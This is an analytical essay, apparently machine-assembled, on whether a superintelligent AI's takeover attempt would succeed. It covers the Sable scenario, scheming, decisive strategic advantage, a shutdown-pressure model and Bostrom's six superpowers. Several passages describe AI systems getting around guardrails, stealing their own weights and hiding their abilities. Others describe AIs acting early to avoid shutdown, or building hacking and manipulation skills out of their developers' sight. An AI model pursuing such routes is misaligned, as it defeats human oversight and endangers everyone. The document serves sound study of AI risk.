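# Would a superintelligent AI's takeover attempt succeed? The argument from cognitive advantage

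## The claim and the argument behind it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effective control of the world against humanity's wishes. Much of the writing on this risk is about whether advanced systems would be misaligned, meaning that their goals would differ from the ones their designers intended, and whether such systems would seek power. A further question is whether a misaligned system that tried to take control would succeed. Several authors say that a system far more intelligent than humanity almost certainly would.

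Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrate the claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a story about a fictional AI named Sable. Kraus (2025) retells the plot in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. It gets around its guardrails, secretly steals its own weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and runs a copy that nobody monitors. It gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Then it improves itself into a full superintelligence, invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, and covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels.

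Kraus thinks the book's case is unproven. He points out that a better-prepared world might have stopped Sable at each obstacle in the story. The company could have guarded the weights, for instance, and the laboratories could have tightened their security. Sable is also less than a superintelligence when it begins its attempt.

### The terms

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. In *Superintelligent*, an encyclopaedia entry last revised in 2016, Yudkowsky allows for domains where nobody can improve on good human play. In tic-tac-toe, for example, correct play on both sides always ends in a draw, so a superintelligence cannot beat a competent person. Whether taking over the world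 is also a contest that no amount of intelligence can win is a question of fact.

Definitions also differ over whom the machine has to surpass. Yudkowsky and Soares describe in one place a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and in another a system smarter than humanity collectively. An AI could meet the first standard but fall well short of the second. The second matters more in a takeover, where the AI would face governments, companies and armies, and whatever AI tools they had by then. The capability gap is the difference in cognitive ability between the AI and all of these opponents with their AI tools.

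An AI is scheming when it hides misaligned goals from its overseers in order to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes this from milder kinds of deception. An AI may pretend to be more aligned than it is only because careless human feedback rewards the pretence. It may also understand its own training process and optimise for reward within it. A schemer optimises for reward as a way to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Schemers are the hardest to catch because they behave well on the tests that developers design to expose their motives.

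Takeover means any seizure of effective control by AI systems against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines it more narrowly. It requires that misaligned AIs end up with effectively all power, and it excludes power they gain by trading with humans and largely keeping their side of the deals.

The success conditional is the probability that a takeover attempt succeeds, given that a misaligned AI makes one. It often appears in the literature as an assumption. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call it plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity if it wanted to, then ask the reader to assume this so that they can discuss what such a system would want. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, but someone still has to examine whether such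 a system could dominate humanity.

### Takeover and extinction

A successful takeover need not kill everyone. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of literal human extinction is about 25%, and about half of the people alive at the time would die in expectation. The second figure combines the 25% chance that everyone dies with an average death toll of about 35% if humanity survives (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

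He thinks the AIs' industrial expansion would kill humans as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the AIs acted to prevent it. But he argues that keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Even a very faint preference for human survival might therefore be enough for the AIs to spare people, and he thinks they would more likely than not have one. A reader who replied beneath the notes accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's position, treats human extinction as the expected outcome of building superintelligence with present methods.

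Greenblatt's estimate includes some deaths caused by the takeover itself. An AI could kill many people to win or to hold on to power afterwards, and he expects weaker AIs to do more of this because they would find it harder to win by other means. Failed attempts could also kill many people, so a low probability that an attempt would succeed does not rule out disaster.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed, even though humans would have little chance of protecting themselves against a misaligned superintelligence. It starts from a world in which humans can impose credible sanctions, then weakens their position step by step until they face a single powerful system with no long-term stake in humanity's future. The analysis is mainly about what a far stronger party would choose to do, and gives no reason to think that such a party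 would lose if it fought.

### A chain of probabilities

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lays out the whole risk as six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
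3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with damage above a trillion dollars.
5. Their power-seeking scales to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The claim that a superintelligent AI would succeed if it attempted a takeover is closest to Carlsmith's fifth premise. But his premise concerns power-seeking in aggregate, so many systems could together disempower humanity without any one of them trying to take over the world.

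A shorter chain shows how much hangs on the success conditional. Every number in this table is invented.

| Step | If attempts nearly always succeed | If attempts usually fail |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI able to make an attempt comes to exist | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It makes an attempt, given that it exists | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The attempt succeeds, given that the AI makes it | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Takeover (the product) | 0.19 | 0.04 |

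Two people who agree entirely about misalignment and motives can thus assign takeover probabilities that differ almost fivefold. Multiplying those probabilities by Greenblatt's 25% would give extinction probabilities of roughly 5% and 1%.

However, the steps are not independent. Carlsmith lists a high enough chance of successful escape or takeover as one of the conditions for scheming to be worthwhile. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a sufficiently superior system should find disempowering humanity easy and so need few resources to do it, which gives it more reason to try. Better defences may therefore first reduce the number of attempts, leaving those with good odds of success.

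The conditional also concerns one attempt at a time. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, ten independent attempts would produce at least one takeover about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts would hardly be independent, since a failed one might be a warning shot, meaning it does recoverable harm and alerts people to the danger. If the first attempt is nearly certain to succeed, people are unlikely to get that warning. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that the book compares the problem to landing a spacecraft on Mars because engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand and the landing has to work the first time.

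### The argument in four premises

The idea dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In a passage that Gizmodo reprints, he reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion".

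*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), published in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, warns against assuming too early that one understands AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. An outline of his reasoning, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lists the ability to bring all resources on Earth under control as a separate premise from any about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares devoted a chapter of their 2025 book to whether a takeover would succeed, and titled it "We'd Lose", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

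Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Gap: the AI that makes the attempt far exceeds its opponents in cognitive ability.
2. Conversion: an AI can turn such ability into power, starting from little more than a network connection.
3. Decisiveness: once it has enough of that power, nobody can resist it or reverse what it has done.
4. Patience: such a system waits until it can win.

Conclusion: a takeover attempt is close to certain to succeed.

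To illustrate the gap, MIRI describes what it considers a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI admits that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time, but it still expects very fast progress. The premise concerns the system that makes the takeover attempt, not what AI might become a decade later.

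AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes how an AI that starts on the internet could convert its cognitive advantage into power. It pays or blackmails people to act for it, breaks into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually controls robots and other machinery. The book's real-life example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an X account that asked its audience for money to rent a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This is decent evidence that software can get money, but weak evidence about whether it could keep the money, or anything bought with it, once governments wanted to stop the software.

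The strength of the conversion premise depends on how "intelligence" is defined. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory explainer, counts any trait that goes into making effective decisions as intelligence, and concludes that intelligence confers a kind of power. That definition makes the premise nearly true by definition. Carlsmith uses the word for abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and explicitly excludes success at achieving objectives. His usage leaves open how much power a given amount of intelligence can provide, and an argument that shifts from this narrow sense to the broad one assumes the answer.

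MIRI argues that a superintelligence would gain a decisive technological lead over everyone else, like the lead that would let a 21st-century army crush an 11th-century one. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Kraus doubts that the AI would face only humans, because there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by then, and some of them might side with people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them loyal, and that the agents might collude with one another instead.

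Patience matters more to the argument than its place at the end of the list suggests, because it is supposed to rule out a clumsy early attempt. MIRI thinks that behaving well until a chance comes is a strategy obvious enough for fairly unintelligent humans to carry out, so a superintelligence would do it easily. But PauseAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, argues in *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* that the first system to take over can shut out the rest, so a rational one moves as soon as it can.

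Human overseers also put the AI under time pressure, because they may shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that, if it does not confront its overseers, earns a reward r at each step until they shut it down, which they do with probability p per step. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor γ, never confronting them is worth r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). With γ at 0.99, a 5% chance of shutdown at every step reduces that value to about a sixth of what it would be with no risk of shutdown. An AI in that position may prefer a poor chance of success now to a better chance later, since it would probably be shut down before the better chance came.

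### The unlimited mind and the first attempt

If the four premises hold of the same system at the same time, the conclusion follows. They are easy to grant for a mind without practical limits, unless world conquest is like tic-tac-toe, where extra intelligence soon stops helping. PauseAI states its own conclusion as a limit, saying that the likelihood of takeover approaches certainty as AI surpasses human capabilities. That could be true and still leave open how likely takeover is by systems that fall short of the limit.

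Let s(g) be the chance that an attempt succeeds when the capability gap is g. The argument supports the claim that s(g) is close to 1 when g is very large. The success conditional is an average of s(g), weighted by how often AIs make attempts at each size of gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attempts succeed 99% of the time across a vast gap and 20% of the time across a modest one. If nine in ten attempts come from vastly superior systems, the success conditional is about 91%. If only one in four does, it is about 40%, even though the chance of success at each gap is the same in both cases.

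There is reason to expect some takeover attempts to come from AIs at the lower end of the capability range. MIRI observes that the first AIs to cross a dangerous threshold, such as plotting to deceive their evaluators, are relatively bad at their new skills. MIRI's point is that observers then dismiss the danger too soon, but the observation also suggests that a first takeover attempt could be carried out badly. Kraus adds that a moderately superhuman system might find it hard to invent anything like Sable's microscopic factories.

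According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that even an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people do and work without breaks. If they are right, s(g) is already high when the gap is small, and it hardly matters which system tries first. But this is a far stronger claim than the one about superintelligence, and the gap premise cannot support it. A moderate genius does not think much better than its opponents, so the AI's speed and numbers would have to make up the difference.

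Kraus also finds no clear reason in the book to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AIs powerful enough to be a point of no return. If capability rises gradually instead, there will be a period when AIs can attempt a takeover but are too weak to succeed.

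## Decisive strategic advantage

If AIs can attempt a takeover while they are still too weak to succeed, the argument has to specify when an AI is strong enough. Bostrom's answer is that an AI is strong enough when it has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. An actor can have such an advantage and never use it. Whether an AI has one depends on everyone else's technology and resources, so an AI that could overpower a world with no other advanced AI might have no chance in a world full of systems almost as good.

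Most technological leads are far smaller than this. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports his historical examples, in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The value of such a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. If one project is six months ahead of another on the same path, it is about 1.4 times as capable when capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable when it doubles every month. This is why Bostrom thinks a project could begin its own rapid improvement shortly after the leader and still be far less capable when the leader reached superintelligence. Leaks, imitation and government seizure can all reduce the leader's advantage.

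A decisive strategic advantage is also different from a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom (2005) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. Countries could create a singleton by agreeing to form a democratic world republic, even if none of them had the power to conquer the others. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage could also choose not to create one. Bostrom worries about a case that involves both, in which the leader uses its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. Surveillance and other security technology might then make its rule permanent, even if the original lead would otherwise have lasted only a few years.

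Many AIs can be very capable together without any one of them having a decisive advantage. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity while working for thousands of different owners. The copies would then have no common strategy. She notes that new technologies usually end up divided among many owners like this.

Kaj Sotala thinks that world domination is too high a bar for deciding which AIs are dangerous. His *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) defines a major strategic advantage as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning serious worldwide harm with ten million or more deaths. An AI that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one. In one of his scenarios, several mediocre AIs rebel despite poor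 odds because each expects a stronger rival to win if it waits. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, according to Carnegie Council's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2010). Bostrom uses the four years in between, when only the United States had the weapon, as an example of a lead that might have been decisive.

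*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tentatively guesses that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive and that a two-year lead would not have been. Several readers disagreed, pointing out that the United States had few bombs and that the slow bombers carrying them would have had to get past the new jet fighters. The Soviet army could have answered an attack on Moscow by invading Western Europe. Much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at sites that American planners could not locate, and a first strike with the whole stockpile would have left the United States with no bombs in reserve. A commenter in Grace's reading group added that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and still recovered.

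These objections come from forum comments, which put the American stockpile in 1948 at anywhere from barely a dozen bombs to just under a hundred. The objections hold across that range. A defender of the example can reply that the United States only needed to frighten the Soviet Union out of building a bomb, which would have been easier than ruling it. Even then, the United States would have had to keep up the threat against every other country that might later want nuclear weapons.

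The monopoly was probably a large lead that had not yet become decisive. One of the LessWrong readers thought it would have become decisive after ten years, with more and better weapons. Wu (2022) also concludes, in a student dissertation titled *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that the gap was too small for dominance, and adds that rivals usually need less time to find a way to resist than a leader needs to take control.

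AI could be scaled up much faster than the bomb was. Building a large arsenal took years of industrial work after the first bomb, whereas a developer can copy a finished program at once onto as many suitable computers as it has. Extra copies would not supply weapons, however, so an AI that needed physical force would face some of the same delays.

Some prominent people did want to use the American lead. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article based on Bostrom's chapter, describes two options. The United States could build up its arsenal, threaten the Soviet Union and strike if the threat failed, or it could use its monopoly to bring about a world government. The mathematician John von Neumann argued for preventive war. Perkins finds in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell also publicly supported a version of it soon after the Second World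 War.

The American government tried a mild form of the second option with the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear weapons under an international agency and removed the great powers' veto over punishments for violations. Stalin refused because the Western side could outvote him. The Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* explains that news of Soviet atomic espionage, which came out in late 1945 and early 1946, also made it harder for President Truman to argue in Washington for giving up the bomb in return for a promise from Stalin.

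A first strike would have caused enormous human and moral harm, and the public might not have supported it. Even if the nuclear monopoly gave the United States a decisive advantage for a time, the government also did not know when it would end. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes how American decisions about diplomacy, deployments and demobilisation depended on the length of the monopoly. The Soviet test shocked Western governments, which had expected several more years.

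### Why an AI might act where a government would not

Bostrom argues that the factors that restrain human groups would restrain an AI less. Wu quotes his list: "bounded utility functions, non-maximizing decision rules, confusion and uncertainty, and coordination problems". Dialogue Review adds the costs of the takeover itself to the list.

Under a bounded utility function, having more hardly matters past some point. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a fair coin toss that might double it, and governments are similarly cautious with their territory. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would have no such reluctance. People also follow rules that don't maximise anything, such as refusing to start an aggressive war whatever the expected gain. Human conquerors must also coordinate supporters who trust one another. If 60% of a population can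 disenfranchise the other 40%, a faction within the 60% may wonder whether it will be next. Finally, a takeover might do much less harm if an AI found a way to disarm every country without killing anyone.

A simple model of risk attitudes gives victory a value of 1, defeat a value of 0 and the present situation a value of q. An actor that maximises expected value attempts a takeover when its chance of success exceeds q. A government that is fairly content with the world might put q at 0.9, so it would want a better than 90% chance of winning. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month might put q at 0.1.

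This supports Bostrom's claim that an AI would be more willing to use a decisive advantage. But it also means that the AI might act without one. In the example, it would try at any chance of success above 10%. The features that make the AI bolder than a government don't make it any stronger. They do make it less likely to wait, which counts against the patience premise.

A superintelligent AI also might not be perfectly united. Copies of one model could develop different goals after further training, and even identical copies might each have mainly selfish goals. They would then need to coordinate much as people do. Wu accepts Bostrom's list but notes that controlling the world might not be the best way for an AI with several goals to achieve them.

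Fighting is also wasteful, even against a weak opponent. An AI powerful enough to defeat everyone might get most of what it wanted through trade and have little to gain from war. One answer is that people remain a threat as long as they can build rival AIs. Another is that the damage from a war on Earth would matter little to an AI that wanted the resources of the whole solar system.

### How large the lead would have to be

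Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a short dissent to Grace's post. He argued that a small group with a new technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and that it normally sells or leases the technology, which is worth more when more people use it. He thought a project with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, a jump he considered conceivable but unlikely.

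In the discussion below the post, he added that even this would leave the project with only a modest share of world output. If the project started with $1 billion, a 10,000-fold rise would give it $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2014. A 1,000-fold rise would give it $1 trillion, less than world military spending that year.

Leading AI laboratories have since become much larger. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a laboratory assumed to spend $50 billion a year. The world totals in both columns are rough.

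| | Christiano's project (2014) | A large laboratory (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $1 billion | $50 billion |
| World output | $80 trillion | $120 trillion |
| World military spending | $1.8 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Project's output after a 1,000-fold rise | $1 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Project's output after a 10,000-fold rise | $10 trillion | $500 trillion |
| Rise needed to match military spending | 1,800-fold | 60-fold |
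| Rise needed to match world output | 80,000-fold | 2,400-fold |

On these figures, a laboratory would now need a 60-fold rise in productivity, compared with 1,800-fold in 2014. A 60-fold rise is still enormous, but it is much easier to imagine. The growth of the laboratories has therefore weakened this argument against a decisive advantage.

The difficulty remains, because the table assumes that the rest of the world's output stays constant. If everyone else became ten times as productive by renting the same technology, the laboratory would need a 24,000-fold rise to match their output. Laboratories do rent out their models, as Christiano expected. To pull far ahead, a project would have to keep its best system to itself, or a misaligned AI would have to hide what it could do.

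The multiplication also treats a laboratory's whole budget as spending on reasoning. Much of the money goes to other companies for chips and electricity, and an AI that reasons a thousand times better does not get a thousand times as many chips. Multiplying the whole budget is valid only if Soares is right that cognition is the bottleneck.

### Sudden change, theft and key assets

Christiano broadly concluded that a decisive advantage would require fast change, especially change that surprised most of the world. This could be a jump in capability or a sudden change in what resources are worth. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if its kind of research became far more valuable than everything else. He thought this was not too likely, since it would also have to be unanticipated. If investors and governments saw it coming, they would buy into the company or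 build rivals beforehand.

A commenter in the reading group, diegocaleiro, replied that Christiano had set the requirement too high. A project would not need half of the world economy if it could dominate a smaller but more important part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. It could also steal wealth, and if it did so faster than the economy grew, it would eventually own most of the world's wealth. He suggested that an AI might impersonate companies by taking over their accounts and signatures. It could also disrupt its opponents' ability to coordinate, as the Italian mafia did when it corrupted parts of the police.

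The reply is right that dollars are a poor measure of power, since the Spanish conquerors of Mexico and Peru commanded a tiny share of the world's wealth. Its suggestion of large-scale theft is less convincing. If the world economy produces $120 trillion and grows by 3% a year, a thief would have to take more than $3.6 trillion annually to outpace it, and governments would notice well before that. Christiano similarly said that a very rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He granted that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with the unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared when human-level AI looked plausible.

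The reply is stronger when it appeals to control of a few key assets, although some assets give more power to destroy than to rule. Sotala observes that someone authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. An AI that gained the same authority would have a major strategic advantage. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI came out of the war in control, with working power stations and computers and people or machines to maintain them.

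*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) includes a slower route, in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans by gradually accumulating power. As AIs make up more of the economy, people have more incentive to give them further control. This route contradicts Christiano's requirement of fast change only if the AIs act together or one of them ends up with most of the power.

### Criticisms of the path to an advantage

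Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, provisionally accepts that a system with enough intelligence relative to others would have a decisive strategic advantage. He denies that a system could get there by modifying itself. Bostrom models the growth of intelligence as

dI/dt = O / R

where I is intelligence, O is the effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, meaning how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system works on itself, O rises with I. With R constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Benthall points out that R may rise too, because the easy improvements come first. If O and R both rise in proportion to intelligence, the rate of growth settles at a constant and there is no explosion.

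Benthall then applies this to prediction, which he thinks any intelligent system must be good at. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only up to the limits of its hardware. It cannot reason its way to better starting assumptions, because in his model these are whatever the system believed before it saw any evidence. It can collect more data, but only by interacting with the outside world. He concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who holds data and hardware.

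The limits Benthall describes are real, but they may be very far away. For most problems of interest, perfectly accurate prediction from evidence would take more computation than any physical machine could do, so a system could improve enormously without coming near perfect accuracy. The AI's opponents face the same limits, and a decisive advantage requires only that the AI be far ahead of its opponents. In most takeover stories, the AI also buys or steals more hardware and data. Benthall says his argument is not decisive, but it does count against the idea of a program that becomes all-powerful by thinking about its own code. It also implies that defenders could usefully control access to computers and data.

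Work from MIRI itself raises a more awkward point for the argument. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a future in which the United States government races to build advanced AI and tries to control its development worldwide. The challenges they list include maintaining a lead over other countries and turning that lead in AI into a decisive advantage, and they treat how to do the latter as an open research question. So although they expect extinction by default, they do not assume that whoever has the best AI can dominate everyone else.

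MIRI could fairly answer that a government with a moderately better AI is in a weaker position than a superintelligence that exceeds humanity in every relevant activity. But the first AI to attempt a takeover may also be only moderately better. Barnett and Scher also describe a world in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects, or threaten to, before anyone gets too far ahead. This would keep leads small if it worked, but they note that it works only while countries can see what their rivals are doing and interfere. A secret project, or an AI that hid its abilities from its own developers, would be much harder to stop this way.

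The way power is usually distributed also gives some reason to doubt that a single AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Personal wealth, company revenue and national power are all distributed very unequally, but one holder rarely has more than 80% of the total. If AIs resemble companies or countries, a single dominant AI would be unusual. If AIs are to people as people are to other animals, it would not be surprising for AIs to hold nearly all the power, though one AI would not necessarily hold it all. Which comparison fits better depends on how large the capability gap is.

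### The danger of circularity

Someone who claims that a sufficiently superintelligent AI would win could answer an example of an AI that loses by saying that it was not sufficiently superintelligent. If that answer is always allowed, "sufficiently superintelligent" just means "able to win", and the claim is true by definition.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar charge against the book's definition of intelligence, which includes steering the world as well as predicting it. The reviewer objects that an economist can understand markets without directing them. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in their online resources that good prediction sometimes requires steering, for example to run an experiment. The reviewer accepts this but replies that a weather model that could run experiments would still not control the weather.

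Sotala believes the danger is real, but he comes close to conceding the point when he writes that people are interested in superintelligence because "by assumption" it has the abilities that a takeover requires. Assuming this is a sensible way to prepare for the worst case, but it isn't evidence that the worst case will happen. Benthall complains that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a way that anyone could quantify, which makes it hard to say how much would be sufficient.

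Even without such a measure, the claim has some content. It implies that s(g), the chance of success at capability gap g, approaches 1 as g grows. This would be false if some defences worked against any intelligence, so that the chance levelled off at, say, 0.6. But the claim is about very large gaps, so nobody can apply it to a particular AI unless they can measure g without first knowing who would win.

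Historians of the nuclear monopoly can count bombs, measure the range of bombers and date the Soviet test without deciding whether the United States could have dominated the world. So the claim that a four-year lead was decisive can be false, and people can use evidence to argue about it.

For AI, the measure would have to come from tasks that evaluators can score separately from any takeover, such as how long a research project the system can complete or how often it breaks into a well-defended network. It would have to compare the AI with opponents equipped with their own AI tools, since a decisive advantage is a lead over those opponents. It would also have to specify the AI's starting resources, because an AI with an army is in a different position from one with a bank account. Someone could then predict in advance, for example, that an AI able to complete year-long engineering projects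 without help would succeed at least 95% of the time against opponents whose best systems manage only month-long ones, even if it started with just an ordinary cloud account.

War games, security exercises and competition between companies could test that prediction indirectly, by showing how quickly the odds improve as the measured gap grows. If the odds stopped improving at some point, that would count against the claim. Grace suggested something similar when she asked whether any project had ever gained a decisive advantage on a scale smaller than the world, and what it had looked like.

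A single score for an AI's overall ability would probably not be enough to judge whether it is dangerous. Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare or social manipulation, while remaining unimpressive at everything else. How skilled it would have to be also depends on the defences it faces. For example, it would need more skill in biological warfare to pose a major risk in a world with good biodefences than in one without them.

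## Bostrom's six cognitive superpowers

Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, argues that the crucial capabilities he lists could emerge anywhere between narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, and full superintelligence. Bostrom's earlier list, in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, is similar and names six skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. In his terms, a system has a cognitive superpower when it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation in a strategically useful skill.

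*Superintelligence 8*, the post on this chapter in Grace's reading group, lists what an AI could use each of the six superpowers for. The last column below applies Bostrom's standard to each skill.

| Superpower | The skill | Use in a takeover | What would count as having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving AI systems, including itself | Raising its own intelligence | Improving AI much faster than all other AI researchers and their tools together |
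| Strategizing | Planning and forecasting | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition | Making much better plans than all governments, armies and companies could make together |
| Social manipulation | Understanding and persuading people | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do | Having much more persuasive skill than all other persuaders combined |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Stealing money, hardware and infrastructure; escaping human control | Being much better at this than all other hackers and security teams combined |
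| Technology research | Inventing and designing new technology | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Inventing much more than all other laboratories combined |
| Economic productivity | Doing intellectual work that people pay for | Earning money to spend on the takeover | Doing much more of this work than everyone else combined |

### A standard far above expert level

An AI that found security flaws as well as the best hacker alive would not have Bostrom's hacking superpower, though a criminal gang or an intelligence agency would pay a great deal for it. A thousand copies of it would make an excellent team, but the world has many security teams, and they would have AI systems too.

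The AI has one of the six superpowers only if its ability at that skill is well above the combined ability of everyone else with their tools. This advantage can shrink while the AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times better in a year and everyone else becomes twenty times better, the ratio of its ability to theirs halves. Carlsmith likewise holds that whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeds depends on both its absolute capability and the opposition it faces. He points to the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers". A system that is a superb hacker in absolute terms may still fail against the defences of its own time.

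Bostrom defines a "wise singleton sustainability threshold". A set of capabilities exceeds it if a patient, internally united agent with no opponents could use them to take over much of the accessible universe. The threshold seems to be low, and human intelligence already exceeds it. The obstacle to conquest is therefore mostly other people, so the right test for a takeover is how the agent's abilities compare with everyone else's.

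The meaning of "combined ability" isn't always clear. For economic productivity, one can add up what everyone produces, but a thousand planners do not make a strategic plan a thousand times better, and rival governments would not pool their planners anyway. One commenter in the reading group was not sure what superpower-level strategy would look like unless it turned into exceptional skill at something more specific.

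Another commenter could not imagine superpower-level social manipulation. Someone suggested that the AI would study a person's internet activity to work out what, if anything, would persuade them. The commenter replied that this was only pressure on an individual and not social. Persuading one guard and winning over a whole population are different skills, and a takeover plan might depend on only one of them.

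An AI with all six superpowers would be better than everyone else combined at planning, persuasion, hacking, invention and productive work, so it would be close to having a decisive strategic advantage almost by definition. It is harder to establish that an AI could acquire all six.

### How one superpower could lead to the others

Bostrom does not assume that an AI starts with all six superpowers. He distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do after building new abilities. Once a system can raise its own intelligence far enough, Bostrom writes, "all other intellectual abilities are within a system's indirect reach", including empathy and political acumen. Humans have done something similar, since programmers who play chess badly have written programs that beat grandmasters.

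Suppose an AI has only the intelligence amplification superpower and works on AI research inside the company that built it. It might acquire the other five in this order, starting with the ones that need the least from outside.

1. Hacking. The AI trains itself on copies of ordinary software, where a test shows immediately whether an attempt worked. It needs computers, and its employer already supplies those. It cannot practise so easily on systems whose software is secret.
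2. Strategizing. The AI trains itself on games, simulations and historical cases. The computers are again available, but feedback is poor, because nobody can score a ten-year plan until ten years have passed.
3. Social manipulation. The AI can learn a lot from text, but to find out what persuades living people it has to talk to them. A widely used system has plenty of conversations. Its developer may be able to read them.
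4. Economic productivity. The AI needs customers and a way to receive money, which usually means a legal identity or a person willing to act for it. Its income then depends on its competitors.
5. Technology research. The AI can do design work on a computer. Some kinds of science also need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and Carlsmith notes that such infrastructure can be quite noticeable.

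Every step in improving the AI uses computing power. Carlsmith observes that if training a system was extremely expensive, training a better one could cost even more, although methods also become more efficient. An AI in a company's research department has an advantage because the company wants it to use the computers, but it has to do so in front of the people most likely to notice something wrong.

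The links also differ in how much a takeover needs them. Suppose each of the five has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others. If the AI needs all five, its chance of success is about 33% (0.8⁵). If any two are enough, its chance is over 99%. These figures are invented, and failures would tend to come together, since an AI that lost its computers would lose every link at once. Still, finding a weak link undermines the argument only if the AI could not do without that link.

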